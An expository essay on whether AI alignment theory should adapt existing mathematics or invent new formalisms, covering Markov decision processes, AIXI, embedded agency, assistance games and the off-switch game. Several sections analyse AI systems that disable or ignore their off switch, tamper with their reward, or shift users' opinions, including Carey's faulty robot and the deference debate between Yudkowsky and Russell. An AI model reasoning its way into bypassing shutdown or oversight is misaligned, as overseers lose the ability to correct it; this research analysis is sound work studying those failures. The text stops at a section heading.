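# Adapting existing formalisms or inventing new ones in alignment theory

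## What it means to adapt a formalism and what it means to invent one

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. Most work on it is experimental, but some researchers want a mathematical theory in which "this system is safe" has an exact meaning that someone could prove or refute. They disagree about where the mathematics should come from. Some take a theory that economists, statisticians or roboticists already use and add whatever they need to study a safety question. Others think the existing theories cannot express the question, and build new ones. Some take an intermediate approach, starting from a known theory and replacing the assumption that fails with a weaker one.

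All of them want a formalism, which is a set of mathematical objects, definitions and rules in which people can state a question and prove theorems about it. Chess shows what a field gains from one. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued that no mere mechanism could play chess. He reasoned that a calculating engine works because each step follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the game as a tree, with positions as nodes and legal moves as branches, and gave a procedure that finds the best move by working back from finished games. Nobody can build the whole tree, but programmers who have the idea of it can say what the shortcuts in a chess program approximate and why they ought to work.

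Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, tell this story because they hope to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess. Poe knew the rules of chess and lacked only a way to represent the game. Much of the dispute over formalisms is about whether alignment today lacks such a representation, as chess did in 1836, or already has something like the game tree that needs only some additions.

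### What alignment theory inherited

The most widely used formalism is the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A solution is a policy, or way of choosing actions, that maximizes expected total reward.

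*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a badly chosen reward. A vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Suppose each cleaning earns one point and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. Cleaning once and stopping earns 1 point, while cleaning and dumping on alternate steps earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3. The calculation is correct, but the designers wrote the wrong reward function. A Markov decision process takes the reward function as given, along with a fixed law for how the world changes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) notes that an exact description of the real world in this form would need an astronomically large set of states.

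Inverse reinforcement learning, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it in 2000, is the task of working out which reward function an actor is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time. An engineer who cannot define good driving can record good drivers instead. Many reward functions will fit any such record (one that gives everything the same reward makes all behaviour optimal), so an algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. The main assumption is that the person behaves optimally, or nearly so, for the reward function being inferred. Some later versions allow for a person who makes random mistakes but takes better actions more often. In the classic form, the learner watches without taking part.

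Decision analysts developed the influence diagram to help people make better decisions (the usual reference is Howard and Matheson, 1984). It is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with special nodes for decisions and for utilities, the quantities the decision-maker wants to maximise. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows also represent cause and effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The choice of posts affects the user's clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. Because of this second path, a system that maximises clicks may gain by changing the user's opinions, and a designer can see this from the diagram before anyone trains the system.

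The diagram is only as good as the choice of variables, and the modeller has to choose which node represents the decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes in a footnote that, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, a causal graph can represent the physical stance towards a system and an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance. A modeller who draws a decision node has therefore already chosen to describe that part of the world as an agent.

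AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is much the most ambitious of the four. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, joined two theories. Decision theory tells an agent how to act when it knows the true probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction tells a predictor what to expect when it does not. The combined agent works roughly as follows:

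- It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives a program that is ℓ bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program starts with weight 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program with half that, so simple worlds count for more.
- It throws out each program whose output conflicts with what has happened so far.
- It takes the action with the highest expected reward across the programs that remain, looking ahead to a set horizon and assuming that it will go on choosing well.

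*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average. Some other agent may do better in any single environment, but no agent earns more on average across all computable environments under AIXI's weights. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter also described a version limited to programs of length l and running time t, but its computation time grows as t times 2^l, which is about 10³⁰ times t for programs of just 100 bits. AIXI is therefore useful as a definition to reason about, but not as a practical design.

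### The line between agent and environment

All four objects separate the agent from the world. In a Markov decision process, the agent is whatever supplies the actions, and the standard set-up has no state in which the agent is broken, copied or rewritten. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. The paper calls agents of this kind "dualistic", and AIXI is its main example. Hutter agrees with this description. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its policy stays fixed whatever happens in its environment.

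A real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world the system acts on. Demski and Garrabrant's second character, Emmy, is in this position. She has no clean input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Embedded agency is the study of agents like Emmy.

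Soares and Fallenstein describe a physical experiment that shows how easily such a boundary can be crossed. In the experiment, published by Bird and Layzell in 2002, a genetic algorithm had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. That solution would not have existed on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

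Guarantees about learning usually require realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses cover the computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. When *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) places a second AIXI in the first one's environment, that environment is no longer among the first one's hypotheses, so the theorem about its good performance does not apply. More generally, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) state in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. This condition fails for any agent that is part of the world it models or that has to deal with other agents as capable as itself.

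Drawing this line causes few problems for a program that can only pick posts, but many more for one that can edit its own code, run into copies of itself, or tamper with the machinery that delivers its reward. Soares and Fallenstein expect that agents that score very well by AIXI's standard would tend to find clever ways to seize control of their own observations, since their reward depends only on those observations.

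### Adapting, generalising and inventing

When an assumption of an existing theory fails, researchers have to decide how much of the theory to keep, from nearly all of it to little or none.

Adapting a formalism means keeping its basic objects and theorems and adding to them. Everitt and colleagues, for example, kept decision analysts' influence diagrams and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, and used them to predict how a trained system will behave. Analysts had used the diagrams to advise decision-makers. Everitt and colleagues added two definitions of incentives and a test on the graph for each. A reader who already knows influence diagrams can follow all of this work.

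Generalising a formalism means replacing one of its assumptions with a weaker one, so that the old theory remains as a special case. Kosoy and Pathak's paper does this for bandit problems. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and each arm gives rewards drawn from a fixed probability distribution unknown to the learner. In their robust version, each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each arm, and an adversary picks from the set in every round. The learner's benchmark is the best reward that someone who knew the true sets could guarantee in the worst case. Kosoy and Pathak show that a standard problem, the stochastic linear bandit, is a special case of a linear version of theirs, so any learner for the new problem also handles the old one. By an existing theorem, every learner for the old problem must, in the worst case, fall short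 of its benchmark by an amount that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. Because the new problem includes the old one, the same bound applies to it.

Inventing a formalism means defining new basic objects. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, took inspiration from Pearl's work on cause and effect but replaced the graphs with a new basic object, a set of possibilities written as a product of separate factors. For example, the four outcomes of two coin tosses are the product of two outcomes for one coin and two for the other. Garrabrant uses the factors to work out what comes before what.

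A line of work can move along this scale. Three years later, *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recast the same idea, showed how to build a factored space model from any causal graph, and proved a theorem that includes a classical theorem about causal graphs as a special case. By the definitions above, that is generalising. Whole programmes are also hard to place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Garrabrant did this work, is the usual example of a group that invents, but Rob Bensinger, a proponent of its programme, describes its problems as attempts to "generalize formal agent models" to embedded settings (quoted in Rice and Manheim, 2022, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*).

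Attempts to embed AIXI in its world range from small changes to large ones. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct change, in which the agent predicts its own actions with the same machinery that it uses for its observations. They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, this predictor can fail to learn a world that only returns the agent's last action as its reward. Whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure is still an open question. They also prove that a normalised version, with its probabilities rescaled to add up to one, does learn deterministic worlds. In 2015, MIRI researchers made a bigger change by widening AIXI's hypotheses to include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter rate this highly, though it still assumes unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, with a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits inside the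 world's computation. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Anyone who moves this far from the original formalism runs the same risk, since a model with few assumptions may contain nothing false and still support hardly any theorems.

People who invent formalisms accept that risk because they think the choice of mathematical objects is still open. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair writes that researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". The research group Dovetail calls the field pre-paradigmatic, a term from Thomas Kuhn's philosophy meaning that it has no agreed concepts, theories or methods. Dovetail therefore states many of its research problems as searches for definitions.

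### From 2014 to 2016

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mostly wrote and spoke about the risks of AI. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it changed its name and turned to technical research in 2013. In a 2014 report, Soares and Fallenstein set out the new agenda and gave the name "agent foundations" to research that seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they should reason and decide. The largest part of the agenda, "highly reliable agent designs", covered realistic models of the world, decision theory, uncertainty about logical facts, and reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself.

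One of the report's rules for choosing topics was that they be uncrowded. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out, mainly because an active community was already working on it. A group that follows this rule will tend to choose topics with the fewest existing formalisms to adapt. In May 2016 MIRI announced a further agenda, on machine learning, to pursue alongside the original one.

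Three documents that come up often in later arguments appeared within a few months of that announcement. In June 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, at Berkeley, published the first paper on assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows. On 6 September, MIRI announced a grant from Open Philanthropy, which had published a review of MIRI's research and its reasons for the grant. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) appeared the same month and gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

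## The case for adapting known mathematics

Stuart Russell, the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, wants to change one thing in the theory of rational agents and keep nearly everything else, including utility functions, probabilities and expected values. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. In his replacement, the robot's goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and uses human behaviour as evidence about them. Russell adds that anyone who did manage to specify an objective completely would "recover the standard model as a special case". His proposal therefore generalises the standard model in one respect, but it leaves the underlying game theory unchanged.

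In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) took a similar approach within machine learning. They wanted to treat accidents as "practical (though often quite general) issues with modern ML techniques", and worried that discussing extreme scenarios leads to imprecise speculation. They described MIRI's work up to then as more philosophical, with little application to modern machine learning, and expected their own approach to be "robustly useful" against both near and distant risks. Although their paper is more a programme of experiments than a mathematical theory, they too chose to build on existing tools.

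### Four arguments for the bet

Existing mathematics comes with theorems and algorithms that researchers can reuse. Amodei and colleagues give an example in their discussion of systems that meet data unlike anything in their training. Econometricians had long worked with models that specify only part of how the data arise. Suppose that some quantity is a linear function of the inputs plus noise. A statistician who assumes only that the noise averages zero at every input can recover the line from one set of data, whatever else is true of the noise, and the same line will still minimise the squared error when the inputs come from a very different source. A safety researcher who recognises this kind of problem can draw on a large family of existing methods, although Amodei and colleagues say they don't know whether these methods can cope with complex situations.

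A shared language also makes mistakes easier to find. Up to 2016, people argued mostly in words about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Some held that it would have no reason to unless somebody programmed in an instinct for survival. Stephen Omohundro had argued that almost any goal supplies a reason, or as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the dispute into a small game with all its assumptions stated. A reader who knows some game theory can check the proofs, or change an assumption and see which results no longer hold. Readers can do this even if they think the result is unimportant, so this argument does not depend on reviewers' enthusiasm.

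Newcomers who already know the tools can contribute quickly, without first spending years learning a private vocabulary. Economists study signalling games, in which one player has private information and sends messages about it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), working in Dublin and Lugano, applied this model to a problem first posed in Berkeley in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. They proved again that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, then extended the analysis to costly messages and to options that the person cannot rank. An earlier extension, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), grew out of a workshop. It covers every possible belief of the robot and every pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

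The last argument is that results of this kind are close to the systems people are building. *Concrete Problems* suggests experiments for each of its five problems. One is to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and require its stated confidence to stay accurate on noisy or accented speech, where systems at the time were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions. Theorists who write in states, actions and rewards are describing the same objects that engineers code. Even so, such work can be far from practical use. Amodei and colleagues thought this of assistance games in 2016, though *AssistanceZero* (2025) has since used them to train assistants that outperformed those trained by rival methods.

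### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot. It keeps the states and discount factor of a Markov decision process, but the next state depends on both players' actions. The reward depends on an extra quantity, θ, which stands for what the person wants. The value of θ is drawn at random at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees the value. At every step both players observe the state, choose their actions and see each other's choice. Both earn the same reward, although the robot cannot see how large it is.

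In the paper that introduced these games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning and changed two parts of it. One was the robot's aim. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward function as its own will end up trying to get coffee for itself. In the new game, the robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, and learning only makes it better at this.

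The other change, treating the person as a player with a strategy, was harder. Under the assumption known as "demonstration by expert", the person always acts optimally for the task, which rules out teaching. A good teacher makes coffee slowly, points out the spare filters and lets the learner spoil a pot or two. In an assistance game, the person and the robot share a payoff, so the person gains by teaching and the robot by learning, and the designer doesn't have to specify either as a goal.

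Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example about office supplies. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. Then a robot, working alone, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. In this case θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An expert makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. From this the robot learns only that θ is above one half, estimates it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. A teacher instead makes one of each, worth 1.00. That would be expert behaviour only if θ were one half, so the robot concludes that the person is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2, so expert behaviour is not the best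 way to teach this robot, even though the robot expects it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves another limit on plain inference from behaviour. Suppose a person with goal A has one best action, and a person with goal B has three equally good ones, including that same action. The robot starts out thinking the two goals equally likely, then sees the person take the shared action. Someone with goal B would have taken it a third of the time, so the odds move to three to one in favour of A, and the robot can be only 75% confident in A even if the person acts perfectly.

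The change from watching to playing could have made the mathematics intractable. Cooperative games in which each player has private information are extremely hard to solve in general, and the standard algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this with a 2013 theorem by Nayyar and others, which replaces the players with one imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees whatever both players can see and gives each of them a rule for turning private information into an action. In general, the coordinator has to track everything each player may have privately observed, which grows at every step. But in an assistance game the only private information is θ, which never changes. With 100 states and 10 possible values of θ, there are only 1,000 combinations to consider.

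The remaining problem is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the full state and so acts on a probability distribution over what the state might be. Researchers already had many algorithms for POMDPs, and the reduction made all of them usable for assistance games. The same theorem shows that the robot can play optimally by remembering only the current state and its current belief about θ.

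The reduced problem was still large, because the coordinator must choose a rule that gives the person an action for each possible θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, nearly ten million, to compare at each step. Most of these solvers repeat a calculation called the Bellman update, which works out the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the person's full knowledge of the game to write a version of the update that avoids this exponential computation and still finds the best solution. They put it into several existing solvers and could also drop the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. This result is about the best example of the first of the four arguments.

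### The off-switch game

The best-known assistance game has a single round, in which a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The person knows what the action is worth, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values.

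Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to the action being worth +4 and 0.3 to it being worth −6, and that being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. If the robot waits, a perfect overseer will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. The difference of 1.8 is the expected loss that the overseer's veto prevents.

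Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They took the reasoning from a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. The robot learns from the person's decision whether the action has positive or negative value. This result underlies Russell's prediction that uncertain machines will be "more robust, controllable, and deferential".

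The robot benefits from waiting because the person's choice carries information. If a faulty fuse cut the power half the time whatever the robot proposed, waiting would be worth only half of 1.0, and the robot would do better to disconnect the fuse. In 2015 Soares and others studied a version of the problem in which the robot has a fixed utility function and knows what it is. The best they could do was to make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

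Real overseers make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the overseer gets the decision wrong, in either direction. Then the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, and waiting is worth

2.8 × (1 − e) − 1.8 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e.

This equals 1.0, the value of acting at once, when e is about 0.39. A robot with these beliefs should put up with an overseer who is wrong a third of the time, but not with one who is wrong 40% of the time. The tolerance shrinks quickly as the robot grows surer that its action is good:

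| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not always treat the bottom rows as a defect. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgment is unreliable. Making robots as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem either. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants waits more readily but is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

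### Assumptions that come with the mathematics

The main objection to adapting is that a borrowed formalism brings its assumptions along, and people who have used it for years may no longer notice them. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious immediately. Amodei and colleagues considered limiting a robot's influence on the world using empowerment, a measure from information theory of roughly how much information the robot's actions could carry about its future situation. They wanted to limit harm, but empowerment measures precision of control. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit because it has two settings. If somebody writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is as high as it can be, even if the robot does no harm.

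Other assumptions do more damage because they look like technicalities. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes "Knows What It Knows" learning, an existing method in which a classifier either answers or reports uncertainty and asks a person. For simple classes of hypotheses, the learner can very probably avoid serious errors while asking only a limited number of questions. We would want this guarantee from a safe classifier, but it depends on realizability, which the real universe will not satisfy. Early work on assistance games likewise followed inverse reinforcement learning in assuming that people choose noisily but rationally.

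Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a failed assumption of this sort affects the off switch. (A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down.) Carey, whose work MIRI funded, supposed that the designers had made a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of cases and −50 in the rest, while a safe action is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, and values the risky action at 54 when its true value is −50. Such a robot prefers the risky action whatever the person advises, and nothing it learns about the person's wishes can change this. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the expected value by 2.5, so even if everything else goes as well as it can, the total expected value is about −1.

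Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, since the faulty robot expects to do very well by ignoring it. Carey then tried the obvious patches:

- If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the button, the person can get an average of 0.9. But a robot that finds a way to avoid reaching the button will take it.
- A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including the sound ones, and the person gets nothing.
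- A reward that exactly makes up for what the robot would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button carries a tiny cost. If avoiding it brings a tiny benefit, say because the robot can use the parts for something else, the person is back to a loss.

The earlier theorems still hold, because they apply to a robot whose beliefs about the person's reward are the right ones given the evidence, and Carey's faulty robot does not have such beliefs. But people want an off switch for failures that nobody foresaw. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

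In the same paper, Carey gives a second example, about a repair that Smitha Milli and others had proposed. Their robot obeys orders for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them well. If the model predicts them badly, the robot defers for good. Carey imagined a robot whose designers had mistakenly given the same label to two actions, one better and one worse. When the person orders the better action, the robot sees an order that it predicted perfectly, so it passes its own test and then does the worse action for ever.

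Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has a broader objection that he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. The robot in the off-switch game defers because the person knows something it does not, but it could also find this out without waiting for a veto. Suppose the robot in the earlier example has a fourth choice, which is to disable the switch, learn by observation what the action is worth, and then decide. If the learning is free and reliable, this choice is worth 2.8, as much as deferring to a perfect overseer and more than deferring to one who makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out this limitation themselves at the end of their 2016 paper.

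If the robot then learns the truth, no great harm follows. Yudkowsky is concerned about a robot whose hypotheses are all wrong. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a machine that considers only hypotheses in which people want the universe full of paperclips, and is uncertain about the colour. When its makers try to switch it off, it has a reason to ask which colour they like but no reason to stop. Once it knows, it has nothing left to learn from them. A capable machine can also foresee that point, so it has a reason to protect itself from the start.

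Russell replied that a machine could end up there only if its prior gave probability zero to every other account of what people want, and that a machine should never be absolutely certain of something false. He argued that a machine that starts from a weak prior will converge on something close to the truth, and that if its final goal delivers 99.9% of the achievable value, people will still be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can write down today would leave the machine, at that point, with an average goal very far from human values.

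Neither of them can prove his forecast about where learning ends up. But Carey and Yudkowsky have the stronger argument on the narrower question of the off switch. The robot defers when its own beliefs imply that deferring is best, and people most need the switch when those beliefs are badly wrong. Russell replies with the hope that designers can get the beliefs right, but a designer who could be sure of that would hardly need the switch. The weak point is the assumption that the learner's hypotheses include the truth. Everyone in the debate took it from ordinary Bayesian theory, where it usually does little harm.

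### What a precise model made possible

Those who favour adapting known mathematics can accept all of this and still count it as support for their view. Carey's argument took a few pages, used the notation of the researchers being criticised, and reused a model they had published months before. Carey could also name the theorem and the premise that failed. Carey did not recommend abandoning the framework, and thought it "quite feasible" to use it to describe a system with a small, verified shutdown module that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. Carey later returned to the question with Tom Everitt, using causal influence diagrams.

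Other researchers have since relaxed the game's assumptions to allow for players whose payoffs differ, people who make other kinds of mistakes, and a penalty for using human attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps and many states, with the original game as a special case. In that special case, the robot's reason to accept oversight comes from rewards it learns rather than from the original's built-in uncertainty about what people want. The designer then has to worry about whether those rewards are right.

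The best example is *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Russell's centre, co-written by Russell. It points out that earlier work assumed the person knows everything the machine knows. This is an odd assumption about a very capable AI, which may have more sensors and think faster. In the paper's version, each player sees only part of the situation.

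Their first example concerns deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. An AI assistant has some code for the job, equally likely to be of a legacy or a modern type, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
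| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person has to decide without seeing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average outcome is −1, so the person says no. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the person says yes. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person still says no to modern code on version 1.0, which prevents the bad outcome there, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal strategy. Even though both players want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational, the assistant acts half the time without giving the person a chance to switch it off.

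So the 2016 result fails once the machine has private information. Garber and colleagues also showed that it still holds if the person knows everything the assistant knows. Always deferring is then optimal, even if neither of them knows the whole truth. The assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but stops asking about one type of code when the person knows the full number. Letting the assistant send messages can have the same effect, and in some games a single extra message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

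Few people would have guessed any of these results from a discussion in words, and Garber and colleagues did not have to prove all of them from scratch. Their result that better information never lowers the payoff the two players can reach together follows directly from a theorem that Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya published in a game theory journal in 2010, for reasons unconnected with AI.

This is substantial but incomplete support for adapting known mathematics. The formalism let people find a hidden assumption, prove what depended on it and work out when the conclusion still holds. It has been less useful for finding remedies, since giving people more information, which seems the natural one, can make an assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues also keep two of the original assumptions, that both players have the same payoff and that both know the structure of the game. Their assistant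 may not know a fact, such as the version number, but it cannot be mistaken about the person's values in the way Carey's faulty robot is.

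## The case for inventing new mathematics

The argument over the off switch was productive because both sides could state the problem in the same few symbols. Researchers at MIRI thought that for most of alignment, people lacked the concepts even to say what the problem was. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2018 essay "The Rocket Alignment Problem" is set in a world where people try to land on the Moon before anyone understands calculus or Newton's mechanics. They can build bigger rockets, but they cannot work out where to point them.

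### The argument from confusion

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, made the argument without the parable in the organisation's 2018 research update. He uses "deconfusion" to mean making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares expects that very capable AI will one day exert enormous forces of optimisation on the world, and that the larger these forces are, the more precisely people will have to aim them. But he admits that if he were pressed to explain what he meant by "optimization" or "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense himself.

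Soares gives an example of a part of the alignment problem that people cannot yet name precisely. A program that plays Go reasons only about the board, so nobody worries that it will take over the world, however much computing power it gets. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't require hypotheses that include the true laws of physics, because ancient humans reasoned perfectly well without the idea that such laws exist. Perhaps it requires a small model of the whole of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares suspects that these questions are themselves confused, and he considers naming a problem precisely to be a large part of solving it.

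This matters because people may be able to build an advanced AI without first getting the concepts straight. Evolution produced human intelligence without a model to guide it. It selected for genes that spread, but the resulting people want things that only roughly correlated with spreading genes, which is why they now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Soares fears that engineers could reach advanced AI in the same way, by repeatedly adjusting a system until it performs well, and find that it pursues something other than what they selected it for.

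Soares uses history as a reason to think that formal concepts would help. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seemed to imply that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor later treated two collections as equal in size when their members pair off one to one. If you put eight new items in front of the list 1, 2, 3, …, the longer list still pairs off with the original, so 8 plus infinity is infinity. The mistake is in subtracting infinity, which has no single answer. Removing infinitely many numbers from the list may leave none, eight (if you remove everything above 8), or infinitely many (if you remove the even numbers). Soares was not as good a mathematician as Cantor, but by twenty he was no longer confused about infinity because other people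 had taught him the concepts.

Michael Faraday's work on electricity and magnetism is a similar case. Faraday had an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and condensed them into three lines, which other physicists could learn and build on.

Soares also argues for inventing concepts instead of borrowing them. He observes that people working alone or far from others have often done the early work in a science. He suggests that isolation makes it easier to develop a new way of dividing up a subject, because people don't have to keep translating half-formed ideas into the language everyone else uses. Soares thinks a shared language gets in the way at this stage, though those who adapt known mathematics count it as one of the main advantages of doing so.

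### How much the history proves

These stories all end well because Soares chose them from the ideas that worked. Failures are also easy to find. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether. The theory was elegant, and it led Peter Guthrie Tait to spend years classifying knots. Mathematicians still study knots, but the theory was wrong about atoms. Nobody knows how many attempts like Thomson's there have been for every success like Maxwell's, so the successes are weak evidence about the odds that a new attempt will work.

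The historical successes give mixed support to the case for new mathematics. Archimedes, who is on Soares's list, used ideas from calculus to do useful work some two thousand years before anyone could teach calculus as a formal subject. Maxwell had Faraday's experiments to formalise. Soares says that most of MIRI's research was, at best, like Faraday's journal, but that journal recorded laboratory experiments. The 2018 update announced a programme of software experiments for testing intuitions, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that MIRI had moved away from agent foundations by 2024. Soares adds that most of his colleagues did not expect a solution to alignment to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations. The examples show that people can resolve a deep confusion and pass on the result easily, but not whether alignment is such a case, or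 whether theorists can resolve it before there is much to observe.

### When to replace a concept

Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide which concepts to replace, since almost any concept looks shaky after enough thought. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Daniel Filan asked Garrabrant which things he was happy to treat as basic. Garrabrant had no fixed list. He looks for more basic concepts underneath a concept when it is critical to what he cares about and its pieces do not fit together.

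His example is decisions, which any theory of agents must account for. The usual account looks makeshift in unusual cases, such as when somebody has predicted your choice by simulating you. By the same rule, an important concept that already works can stay as it is. Garrabrant even keeps models he knows are wrong as long as they give him good ideas. But he was no longer willing to build on his own best-known result, logical induction, because it assumes a notion of time and, as he put it, "I don't know what time is yet". This kind of dissatisfaction led him to factored sets.

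Logical induction is a good example of when new mathematics is needed. Any AI system that reasons about the world will have to guess at the results of calculations it has not done, so a theory of such guesses is important. Standard probability theory can't provide one, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows the result of every calculation.

### Why probability cannot doubt a theorem

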